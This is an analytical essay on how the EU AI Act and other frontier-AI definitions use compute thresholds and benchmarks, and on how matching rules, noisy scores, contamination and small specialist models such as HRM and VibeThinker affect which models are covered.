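Suppose a startup uses 10^21 operations to train a model that only writes geometry proofs. Somebody then publishes a geometry benchmark on which the startup's model beats every leading model. The model produces text, but it was trained with one-hundredth of the compute in the 10^23 criterion and can do only one kind of task. It is not general-purpose, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not apply to it, whatever its benchmark score.

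Now suppose that the startup had trained an ordinary language model with 10^24 operations, including those used for extra training on geometry. The model can still translate, summarise and write simple programs, so it is probably general-purpose. The startup has to meet the lighter duties with or without the new benchmark.

The model used a tenth of the compute at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, so the next question is whether it has them anyway. If it leads in geometry but is well behind in everything else, an any-benchmark rule would cover it, but the Commission's reading would not, because the model is not among the most advanced overall. The Commission could still consider designating it, but the case would be weak with few users and one good result. It would also be hard to explain how skill in geometry creates a systemic risk, which Article 3(65) ties to a significant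 impact on the EU market through a model's reach or through harm to things like public health and security.

The answer would be different if the same small model matched the most advanced models on a wide range of tests. It would then have frontier abilities despite its size, and the power to designate is meant for such models.

### What the Commission and legislators had changed by late 2026

The Commission's guidelines and FAQ describe designation but name no designated model, so they do not show whether the Commission has used this power on a model below 10^25 operations.

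Article 51 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when this is necessary to keep up with the technology. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) summarises an internal note from February, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower. It was unclear whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. These reports suggest that naming benchmarks was not urgent for the Commission.

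Bertuzzi's concern was nearly the opposite of the worry about small models. He wrote that tens of models would probably pass the compute threshold, which reflected the technology of 2023, within months. Many of them could be some way behind the frontier, and providers would have to prove that their models were behind.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, leaves Articles 3(63), 3(64), 51 and 52 and Annex XIII unchanged (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It also keeps the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts on thresholds and benchmarks. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have three months to object to such an act and can extend this by another three. An official list of benchmarks could therefore take six months to come into force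 after the Commission adopts it, a long delay given that models can saturate a benchmark within months.

### Two definitions outside the law

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies, needs a definition of frontier AI to decide which companies can join. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, it explains that it deliberately included more than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. Brundage and colleagues needed a definition for their proposed audits. Both definitions are limited to general-purpose AI, like the EU's, but they set the bar differently:

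| | Evidence | Result needed | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "indicators and benchmarks" | Match or exceed | The most advanced general-purpose models |
| Frontier Model Forum | "a range of conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments" | Outperform | All other models "widely deployed for at least 12 months" |
| Brundage and colleagues | "a broad suite of general capability benchmarks" | No more than a year behind | The state of the art |

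The two definitions outside the law create no legal duties. If the Forum's definition is too broad, the main consequence is that another company may join, so its drafters had less need for precision than a legislature does.

### What happens when a new test appears

A new geometry benchmark is hard to use to bring a small model under the Forum's definition, which contains the words "range" and "conventional", because it is only one test and is too new to be conventional. The definition also requires a model to outperform older models, so a small model that only ties with the leading model from a year ago on a saturated test does not qualify.

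The phrase "or high-risk capability assessments" is less restrictive. These assessments test for dangerous abilities, and some are narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of comparing a new model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of a previously evaluated model. The definition does not clearly require a range of such assessments, and it does not require them to be conventional. A new biology test could therefore bring a small general-purpose model under the definition even if the model's overall performance was unremarkable. This may be desirable, since the Forum is mainly concerned with severe risks, but it comes close to letting any single benchmark in a dangerous subject qualify a model as frontier AI.

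The comparison group also leaves out some models, which makes it easier for others to qualify. A model that a company uses only internally is not "widely deployed", so the group excludes it, however good it is. On a literal reading, the group excludes a model that its developer withdraws after ten months, too.

A new test has less influence under Brundage and colleagues' definition. A geometry benchmark would count only if somebody added it to the suite, and it would then be one result among many. The word "general" in the definition is a reason to leave it out. But Brundage and colleagues do not name the suite, so two auditors could choose different ones and disagree about a model near the threshold. Their definition also covers AI systems, meaning models plus the software and tools around them, so a developer could bring a small model closer to the frontier by giving it better tools.

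### What happens if progress slows

A one-year lag covers a wider range of abilities when progress is faster. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that very few systems would meet their definition if progress slowed, and that more would if it sped up.

On Epoch AI's index, for example, the top score was 166 in September 2026, so a model would need about 166 in September 2027 to be no more than a year behind. If the top score rose by another 14 points, to 180, a developer 8 points behind the leader would have 172 and would qualify. If the top score rose by only 3 points, to 169, the same developer would have 161 and would not qualify, because the same 8-point gap would now represent more than a year's progress.

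If progress at the top stopped completely, the definitions would give different results. Under the Forum's definition, new models would have to outperform the old leaders to qualify, not just equal them. The old leader could still qualify, because each model is compared with all the others. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition, coverage would shrink at first, then grow as more developers reached the same level.

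The EU definition would also cover more models over time, because a model only has to match the most advanced models to qualify. As training became more efficient, small models could reach high-impact capabilities without any new benchmarks. Providers could still argue that these capabilities had become too ordinary to pose a systemic risk, but Article 3(64) would count them as high-impact until someone built a more advanced model.

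## The arithmetic of adding benchmarks under different matching rules

Coverage can also grow without any change to the models when someone publishes another benchmark. How much it grows depends on the matching rule, and arithmetic can show the effect of each rule as benchmarks are added. The match rates used here are assumptions, so the arithmetic doesn't show how often real small models match the leaders.

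### When one match is enough

Under an any-benchmark rule, adding a test can bring a model under the law but can never remove a model from it, provided that the reference model stays the same and the old tests still count. Suppose a small model has probability q of matching the reference model on each test, regardless of its results on the other tests. It fails to match on any given test with probability 1 − q and on all n tests with probability (1 − q)^n, so the probability that the law covers it is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

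| Chance of a match on each test | After 10 tests | After 50 tests | After 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If a model has a 2% chance of matching on each test and one match is enough, the law is more likely than not to cover it after 35 tests. Requiring two matches only delays this, since the chance still reaches 60% after 100 tests. Requiring a match on a fixed share of the tests works much better, because the same model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching on at least half of ten tests.

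Real tests are correlated, which usually lowers these figures. A model that fails one geometry test will probably fail the next. If 100 tests consist of ten groups of ten near-copies, they give the model only about ten separate chances, and its probability of coverage is about 18% instead of 87%. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tests as voters and models as candidates. It measures a suite's diversity by how much the tests' rankings of the models differ, so a suite made of copies of one test has a diversity of zero.

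Coverage also depends on how the match rate varies between models. Suppose the 2% match rate is an average over many small models, of which a fifth are specialists with a 10% chance of matching on each test and the rest have no chance. After 100 tests, the rule covers almost all the specialists and no other models, so coverage stops at 20%. The average match rate is therefore a poor guide to how many models a long list of tests will eventually cover.

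### When a model must match on every test

A rule that requires a model to match the reference on every benchmark has the opposite problem, because a new test can remove models from coverage but never add them. Even a model with a 98% chance of matching the reference on each independent test has only a 13% chance of still being covered after 100 tests.

If a model must match the reference model on every benchmark, chance alone could leave no models in the category. A model that is exactly as able as the reference, but with small random differences in its answers, would score at least as high on about half of all tests if exact ties are rare. It would match the reference on all of four benchmarks about 6% of the time, and on all of ten about 0.1% of the time. An every-benchmark rule therefore needs some tolerance for small differences just to cover models as good as the reference.

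As tests are added, an exemption for models that are worse on every test, like the one in SB 1047, shrinks at the same rate as an any-benchmark rule expands. The chance of keeping the exemption after n tests is (1 − q)^n, where q is now the chance of equalling or beating the harmless comparison model on a single test. A model only slightly weaker than its comparison might have a q of 10%. It would then have a 35% chance of keeping the exemption after ten tests and a 0.5% chance after 50.

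### When the average decides

Suppose a small model trails the reference by an average of g on k equally weighted tests, so its total deficit is k × g. If it leads by d on a new test, the new average difference is (d − k × g) / (k + 1), which is positive only if d is greater than k × g.

If the small model trails by an average of 0.2 across nine tests, its total deficit is 1.8. No single new test scored from 0 to 1 can make that up, since the largest possible lead is 1. But leads add up, so six new tests on which the small model leads by 0.3 produce a tie, and a seventh puts it ahead. Someone who controls the list of tests can therefore reverse the ranking by adding enough tests that favor the small model.

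This protection is also weaker when the list of benchmarks is short or the models' scores are close. If the small model trails by 0.02 on the average of four tests, a fifth test on which it leads by just over 0.08 puts it ahead on the average of all five.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) proposes that similar tests should share their weight, so that adding near-copies does not favour models that are good at the copied task. If the seven new tests in the example were all near-copies of one geometry test and shared a single test's weight, the small model would still trail by 0.15. Whoever builds the suite must choose how to measure the similarity between tests, so a developer could dispute that measure instead of the list of tests.

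Leaving tests out can change the result too. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) averaged the scores of about 55 language models on every possible set of four of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. Across the 70 sets, six different models came first.

A developer can also raise its own scores instead of changing the list of benchmarks. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training data to put it at the top of a leaderboard, assuming it would then get a perfect score on each of those tests. For rankings by average score, they derived the same condition as above, that the total gain must be at least the average deficit multiplied by the number of tests. On 57 MMLU subjects, the median model needed to train on 16. When they ranked models by mean win rate,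 which is how often a model equals or beats others across the tests, the median rose to 44.5.

Under an averaging rule, a developer can keep a model that barely exceeds the reference outside the law by lowering its score on one test by a few points. Under an any-benchmark rule, the developer would have to bring the model's score below the reference on every test where it matches or exceeds the reference.

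### Counting wins instead of averaging scores

Win rates are harder to inflate, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests in which two of three models tie at ten wins each. Adding a fourth model doesn't change how the first three rank against each other on any test, but it puts one of the tied models ahead by 19 wins to 16. If a law used win rates, it could come to cover a company's model because an unrelated company released a worse one.

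A head-to-head count against one named reference model avoids this, since no third model affects it. However, such counts may not identify a "most advanced" model to use as the reference. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on the formal logic questions in MMLU, treating accuracy, speed and answer length as three votes. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 by two votes to one, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. A trigger would probably count only accuracy, but majority votes across tests can produce the same kind of cycle.

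### A recount of 33 models

Hobbhahn and colleagues published a table that makes it possible to try these rules on actual scores. To illustrate their method, they ran 33 models on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options
- GPQA-diamond, difficult questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics test
- HumanEval, a programming test

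They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference for illustration only. If a match means scoring at least as high as GPT-4o, and GPT-4o itself counts as covered, adding the tests one at a time gives these totals:

| Tests used | Any-benchmark rule | Every-benchmark rule | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| + GPQA-diamond | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| + MATH-level-5 | 16 | 7 | 10 |
| + HumanEval | 16 | 5 | 9 |

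The weighted score that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose covers the same nine models as the plain average of all four tests. A rule requiring two matches would cover 11 models, and one requiring three would cover seven.

The totals also depend on how correlated the benchmark results are. Of the 32 models other than GPT-4o, six match it on MMLU-Pro, 12 on GPQA-diamond, 13 on MATH-level-5 and four on HumanEval. If these matches were independent, the any-benchmark rule would cover about 24 models and the every-benchmark rule would probably cover none. The rules actually cover 15 and four. HumanEval added no models under the any-benchmark rule because every model that matched GPT-4o on it also matched on another test.

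The average is more stable than the any-benchmark rule but still depends on which tests are included. Dropping one of the four tests changes the number of covered models from nine to between seven and 11, depending on which one is dropped. Without MMLU-Pro, for example, the average also covers the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Adding a test could have a similar effect, because six models are close enough to GPT-4o that any of them would overtake it with a lead of 0.3 on a fifth test.

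The choice of reference matters even more. If the threshold on each test were the best score in the table, the every-benchmark and average rules would cover no models, and the any-benchmark rule would cover only two, OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview.

These counts are not estimates of how many small models would match under a real law. The table contains well-known general models from early 2025 or earlier, not a sample of small or specialist models, and all four tests are fairly broad.

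### Two suspicious matches

Seven models come under the any-benchmark rule but not the average rule. Five are general models from large AI companies, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini. The other two are small models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and each qualifies because of a mathematics score that is hard to believe.

Llama-2-7B's score of 0.733 on MATH-level-5 is almost certainly an error. It is the third-highest score on that test, slightly above that of o1-preview, a model built for reasoning, but Llama-2-7B scored only 0.083 on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would earn about 0.1. On GSM8K, a much easier test of school mathematics, Meta's own figure for the 7B model is 14.6%, as quoted by Hi-archer in *The result for Llama 2 13B's GSM-8K (8-shot, CoT) is 77.4*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Epoch AI also found that Phi-4, a far newer downloadable model,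 was 29 percentage points behind OpenAI's o1 on MATH Level 5. The 0.733 may be a statistical estimate rather than a measurement, since Hobbhahn and colleagues used estimates to fill a small number of gaps in the table and did not mark them.

Llama-3-8B counts as a match because it scored 0.477 and GPT-4o scored 0.476. On a test with 1,000 questions, that would be a difference of one question. The score is also odd, because the much larger Llama-3-70B scored only 0.255. Without these two models, the any-benchmark rule covers 14.

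There are errors in the other direction too. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, is third from the bottom because it kept reaching its text limit before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the table as a proof of concept with "many known failures". None of the rules would have covered DeepSeek-R1 on these results.

A score that is too high matters most under an any-benchmark rule, because only a model's best result counts. Each added benchmark makes it more likely that one of the model's results is a fluke or a mistake. Under an averaging rule, Llama-2-7B stays far below GPT-4o despite its mathematics score.

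### What should count as a match

Even a properly run test has some noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model giving different answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. After comparing many pairs of models, Wang suggests a rule of thumb that, for many tests, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about the square root of p(1 − p) / N, where p is the score and N is the number of questions. A difference has to be about twice the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By this rule, a test would need almost a million questions to show that Llama-3-8B's lead of 0.001 was real.

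HumanEval has 164 questions. Wang calculates that if one model gets half of them right, another model's score must differ by 11 percentage points to tell the two apart, assuming each model is run once and their answers aren't compared question by question. Comparing answers question by question and averaging over repeated runs reduces this to between two and four points, so a regulator could remove much of the noise with fairly little effort.

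Without such care, noise alone can produce matches. Suppose the reference model's true success rate is 90% on every HumanEval-sized test and a weaker model's is 85%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the weaker model would equal or beat the reference by luck on about 1.6% of these tests. Over 50 independent tests, it would have a 56% chance of at least one match.

Published results are often less certain than they appear. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

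A drafter also has to decide what the score should measure. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not on the wider range. A law about capabilities is presumably concerned with the wider range rather than with skill at, for example, 164 particular programming exercises.

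A definition could count a model as matching the reference unless it is significantly worse. This would be a bad rule for noisy tests, because the smallest and worst tests would cover the most models. If the reference scores 80% on a test with ten questions, a model could trail by almost 25 points and still match, whereas with 1,000 questions the limit would be about 2.5 points.

A better definition would set a margin in advance and require evidence that the model's true score is below the reference by no more than that margin. A small test would then rarely provide enough evidence of a match, which would give regulators a reason to use larger ones. Statistics cannot determine the margin, because it depends on how much weaker a model can be and still need the same safety duties. The same margin can also correspond to different reductions in mistakes on different tests. Scoring five points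 above GPT-4o means making about half as many mistakes on HumanEval, but about a tenth fewer on MATH-level-5.

The choice of margin has a large effect on the 33 models. These totals simply move the bar on each test, or on the average, by five points and again include GPT-4o:

| Rule | Up to 5 points below GPT-4o | At least equal | At least 5 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any benchmark | 22 | 16 | 12 |
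| Every benchmark | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Plain average | 13 | 9 | 7 |

With the lenient margin, the any-benchmark rule covers even Llama-2-13B, which scored zero on three of the four tests. With the strict margin, the rule no longer covers Llama-3-8B but still covers Llama-2-7B, whose mathematics score is 26 points above GPT-4o's. A margin helps with noise but not with an error that large, which a regulator would find only by checking the result or rerunning the test.

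## Small specialised models that matched frontier models on single tests

The mathematics scores of the two small Llama models are hard to believe, but other small models have outscored models hundreds or thousands of times their size. In most of the well-known cases, the larger model was not the best at the time, so a law that compares models with the most advanced ones would have covered fewer of these small models than the headlines suggest.

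### Two tiny puzzle solvers

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for people, but for years they were very hard for AI models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presented HRM, a model with 27 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. HRM learned from about 1,000 examples and solved 40.3% of the original puzzle collection, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

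Neither was the best model available. The technical report *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced a harder set of puzzles, put OpenAI's o3 at 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in May, a month before the HRM paper came out. Wang and colleagues also tested HRM on a public set of puzzles but took the large models' scores from a leaderboard that uses a hidden set. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that HRM solved 32% of the hidden set. That is 2.5 points below o3-mini, a gap that could easily be due to chance on 100 puzzles. HRM solved 2% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

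ARC Prize still considered 32% impressive for such a small model. If HRM had merely adapted to the public puzzles, its score on the hidden ones could have fallen to 10% or less. HRM drafts an answer and revises it over several rounds, and ARC Prize found that allowing one revision instead of none raised its score by 13 points. Its brain-inspired design mattered much less, since an ordinary network of the same size came within about five points.

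HRM is extremely specialised. Its developers trained it on the worked examples from the test puzzles but not on the test answers, so ARC Prize did not regard this as a leak. When ARC Prize left all other puzzles out of the training, HRM still scored 31% on the public set, compared with 41% before. HRM also identifies each puzzle by a code learned in training and receives no worked examples during the test, so it cannot attempt a new puzzle without retraining. It cannot read text or write programs at all.

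*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM's design and cut it to 7 million parameters. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) solved 44.6% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of ARC-AGI-2 on the public sets. Those scores beat the 37.0% and 4.9% of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but were far below the 66.7% and 16.0% of xAI's Grok 4. Like HRM, TRM gives every puzzle its own code, so it probably can't handle new puzzles either.

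Training TRM on the ARC puzzles took about three days on four Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can do at most about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision for training, so the total was no more than about 10^21 operations. This is about a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about as much as the hypothetical geometry startup used.

On ARC-AGI, an any-benchmark rule would not have covered either model if it compared them with the best general model of the time. It would have covered both if it compared them with a model like o3-mini and the regulator accepted scores on the public puzzles. TRM was 22 points behind the best general model on ARC-AGI-1 when it appeared and 54 points behind a year later. As of November 2026, ARC Prize lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

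Newer specialised entries have done better. NVIDIA researchers won the 2025 ARC Prize competition with a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model that scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. The company pointed out that the model had beaten far larger ones, but ARC Prize put Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% at about the same time. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported a winning score of 91.25%. That is within five points of GPT-6.2's score, so a rule with a five-point margin might count it as a match, although the competition used a different hidden test set. The winning programs can all run offline, but they are not necessarily small.

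### A benchmark that the small model's developers made

The HRM paper contains a much better, though less noticed, example of the problem. Wang and colleagues introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a benchmark of unusually difficult Sudoku puzzles. After training on 1,000 of them, HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none. A version of TRM later solved 87.4%.

HRM's result on Sudoku-Extreme is almost exactly what critics of open-ended benchmark lists worry about, because a tiny model beat every large model in the comparison on a new, narrow benchmark. Wang and colleagues did not test the best models of mid-2025, but if those also scored near zero, an any-benchmark rule that counted Sudoku-Extreme would have covered HRM and any other model that solved a few puzzles.

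The small models' success did not carry over to similar tasks. The TRM design that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes when Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it on those instead, and it reached only 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. A high Sudoku score is also poor evidence of frontier capability, because conventional software can solve the puzzles without any training. Wang and colleagues measured the difficulty of their puzzles by counting the guesses such a solver needed, which averaged 22.

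An aggregate rule would exclude these models only if it handled missing scores sensibly. HRM cannot answer MMLU questions or programming problems. If the regulator counted those tests as zeros, HRM's average would be very low. But if the regulator averaged only the scores that exist, a Sudoku model could rank above every general model on a single excellent score. A drafter can avoid this by requiring a minimum number of results across different subjects. A requirement of generality, like the one in the EU AI Act, is simpler because it excludes models that can only fill in grids before any scores are compared.

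### Competition mathematics

Small language models are harder to dismiss, since they can at least attempt most tests. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) described VibeThinker-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They started from one of Alibaba's small mathematics models and trained it on many different worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and learns from its successes, and gave the most weight to problems it solved about half the time. The additional training cost about $7,800, not counting Alibaba's spending on the original model.

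VibeThinker's score on the 2025 questions of AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, rose from 4.3% to 74.4%. The January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 400 times larger, had scored 70.0%. VibeThinker also scored higher than R1 on the 2024 questions (80.3% to 79.8%) and on another contest, HMMT (50.4% to 41.7%). But it scored only 46.7% on GPQA-Diamond, the test of difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%.

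R1 was ten months old when VibeThinker-1.5B was released. OpenAI's GPT-5, released three months before VibeThinker-1.5B, had scored 94.6% on the same 2025 AIME questions. So an any-benchmark rule would have covered VibeThinker-1.5B for its AIME score if the reference model was R1, but not if it was GPT-5.

Its successor is the strongest case so far. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME questions, compared with 95.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, 94.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. The highest score among the large models in the paper's comparison was GLM-5's 95.8%. AIME has 30 questions a year, so VibeThinker-3B was less than half a question behind GLM-5. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5, existed by June 2026, but even a perfect score would have beaten VibeThinker-3B by less than two questions.

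A slower way of running VibeThinker-3B raised its score to 97.1%, above every large model in the comparison. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem and picks out five important claims from each. It checks those claims itself and weights each attempt by the share that pass, raised to the fifth power. An attempt with one bad claim out of five therefore counts for about a third as much as one with none. The model submits the answer with the most total weight. A strict rule that used GLM-5's score as the bar would cover VibeThinker-3B only when it used this method, so a law would have to specify how much computation a model may use during the test.

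Xu and colleagues ran ten benchmarks, five of them in mathematics, and collected published scores for larger models. It is therefore possible to see how each matching rule would have treated VibeThinker-3B, using its ordinary scores and only the tests on which the larger model also has a score:

| Reference model | Tests on which VibeThinker-3B matched it | VibeThinker-3B's average | Reference model's average |
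|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 of 10 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 of 7 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 78.7 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5 | 1 of 9 | 78.7 | 85.4 |

The any-benchmark rule covers VibeThinker-3B whichever reference model is chosen, while the every-benchmark rule and the plain average never do. But its average is close to those of DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, partly because the tests suit the small model. Without GPQA-Diamond and OJBench, a programming test, VibeThinker-3B's average would be 0.8 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2's. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 70.2%, against 82.4% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro.

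Outside mathematics, VibeThinker-3B can also write programs, and it scored 93.4% on a test of following precise instructions. It would probably count as general-purpose in the EU. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models, the family that VibeThinker-3B comes from, on up to 18 trillion tokens (pieces of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of this size would take about 3 × 10^23 operations, three times the Commission's indicative criterion. The lighter duties would then apply, though perhaps to Alibaba and not to Weibo. The heavier duties probably would not, because the model is well behind the most advanced ones overall. Xu and colleagues say it does not match leading general-purpose systems across the board.

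The answer could change if the law compared new models with those from a fixed past date. VibeThinker-3B beats the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 by 91.4% to 70.0% on the 2025 AIME questions and by 89.3% to 41.7% on HMMT, and is 1.3 points behind it on GPQA-Diamond. Compared with the models of early 2025, it looks more like a small model that has caught up in several fields than a specialist that got lucky on one test.

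Xu and colleagues suggest that the results are uneven because a small model can hold the skills needed for problems with checkable answers, such as searching for a solution and correcting mistakes, but broad factual knowledge needs many parameters. If they are right, small models are much more likely to match frontier models on new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and puzzles than on new benchmarks of general knowledge. This is still a hypothesis. The larger VibeThinker model scored 23.5 points higher than the smaller one on GPQA-Diamond, but it also had better training, so comparing the two does not test the hypothesis cleanly.

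### Training on reworded test questions

A small model can also match a large one because its training data resembles the test. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on reworded or translated benchmark questions. It then performed about as well as GPT-4 on several well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval.

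Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. Rewording a question removes most of those runs, so the search misses it. Yang and colleagues also found that 8% to 18% of HumanEval overlapped with widely used public training datasets. A developer could therefore train on near-copies of test questions without knowing it.

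An aggregate rule gives little protection here, because although training on reworded versions of one test raises only that test's score, a developer can train on reworded versions of every test on the list. Developers might well do this to advertise a model, though few would do it to bring themselves under a law, and a benchmark-relative trigger would then cover the model. A test of generality would not exclude Llama 2 either, because it is an ordinary language model that can do many tasks, though badly.

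The VibeThinker results need some caution because the training data may have included test questions. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared a run of ten words with a test question, which would miss most rewordings. They also point out that Alibaba released the original model in September 2024, before the 2025 contests, so that model was not trained on their questions. However, Weibo trained it further after the questions were public.

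Researchers disagree about why Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers. One explanation is that the models had already memorised questions from MATH-500, an older benchmark. Another is that they were already good at this kind of problem and needed little further training. Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that the original model scored only 6.7% on the 2024 AIME questions.

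Testing models on new questions gives better evidence than either argument. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote more than 1,000 new problems in the style of the school mathematics test GSM8K. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems than on the old ones, while the leading models did about equally well on both. Even the models that had apparently learned the old test could solve many of the new problems, so models trained on test-like data often have real ability too.

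Xu and colleagues ran a similar test with programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Each model tried 32 problems four times. VibeThinker-3B passed 123 of its 128 attempts, or 96.1%, compared with 95.3% for GPT-5.2, 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The test covered only 32 problems, but a model that had only memorised old tests would be unlikely to do this well, so VibeThinker-3B is probably a real specialist. Better checks for leaked questions would therefore not solve the legal problem, because a specialist can match frontier models on one test without being a frontier model.

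### How often small models match

These cases show that a small model can match much larger ones on a single test, and that this can happen as soon as a new narrow benchmark is introduced. They don't show how often it happens, because developers rarely publish papers about small models that did badly. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to choose the small models and the benchmarks before seeing any results.

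The VibeThinker-3B paper incidentally provides some evidence, because it lists the scores of ten other small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the same ten benchmarks. One score is missing, and none of the other 99 matches DeepSeek V3.2's score on the same benchmark. Five fall short by five points or less, all on the science test or the two instruction-following tests.

That suggests matches are uncommon for ordinary small models, at least on well-known benchmarks, which would fit the earlier suggestion that a few specialists account for most matches. But Weibo chose these models as competitors for its own, and related tests tend to give related results, so the 99 comparisons provide much less evidence than 99 independent ones would. The list also includes no test as narrow as Sudoku-Extreme, where matches could be far more common.

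### Narrow models that could be dangerous

Covering a specialised model might be right if its speciality is dangerous, although it has looked like a mistake so far. This is why Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular types of risk to a general definition of frontier AI.

Biological sequence models are the clearest example. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or design proteins. Many cannot answer a question in English, so benchmarks of general ability do not measure what they can do, and they do not meet the EU's requirement of generality.

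President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10^26 operations, would have covered some important models. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, announced in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, and the Arc Institute's DNA model Evo 2, from 2025, took about twice as many. But the lower threshold would have missed AlphaFold 2, which transformed the prediction of protein structures and took only about 3 × 10^21 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. It can also cover a large model that poses little danger.

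Assessments of the risk have been mixed. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies concluded that existing biological tools could help design fairly simple things, such as toxins, but not an entirely new virus. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used DNA models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, but the result shows how quickly such an assessment can become dated.

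RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading biological AI tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They put 13 in the highest category of concern, and most of those were fully open for anyone to download. Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards, but most of the 375 may not need them. The index is more useful to a legislator because it separates a worrying minority of tools from the rest.

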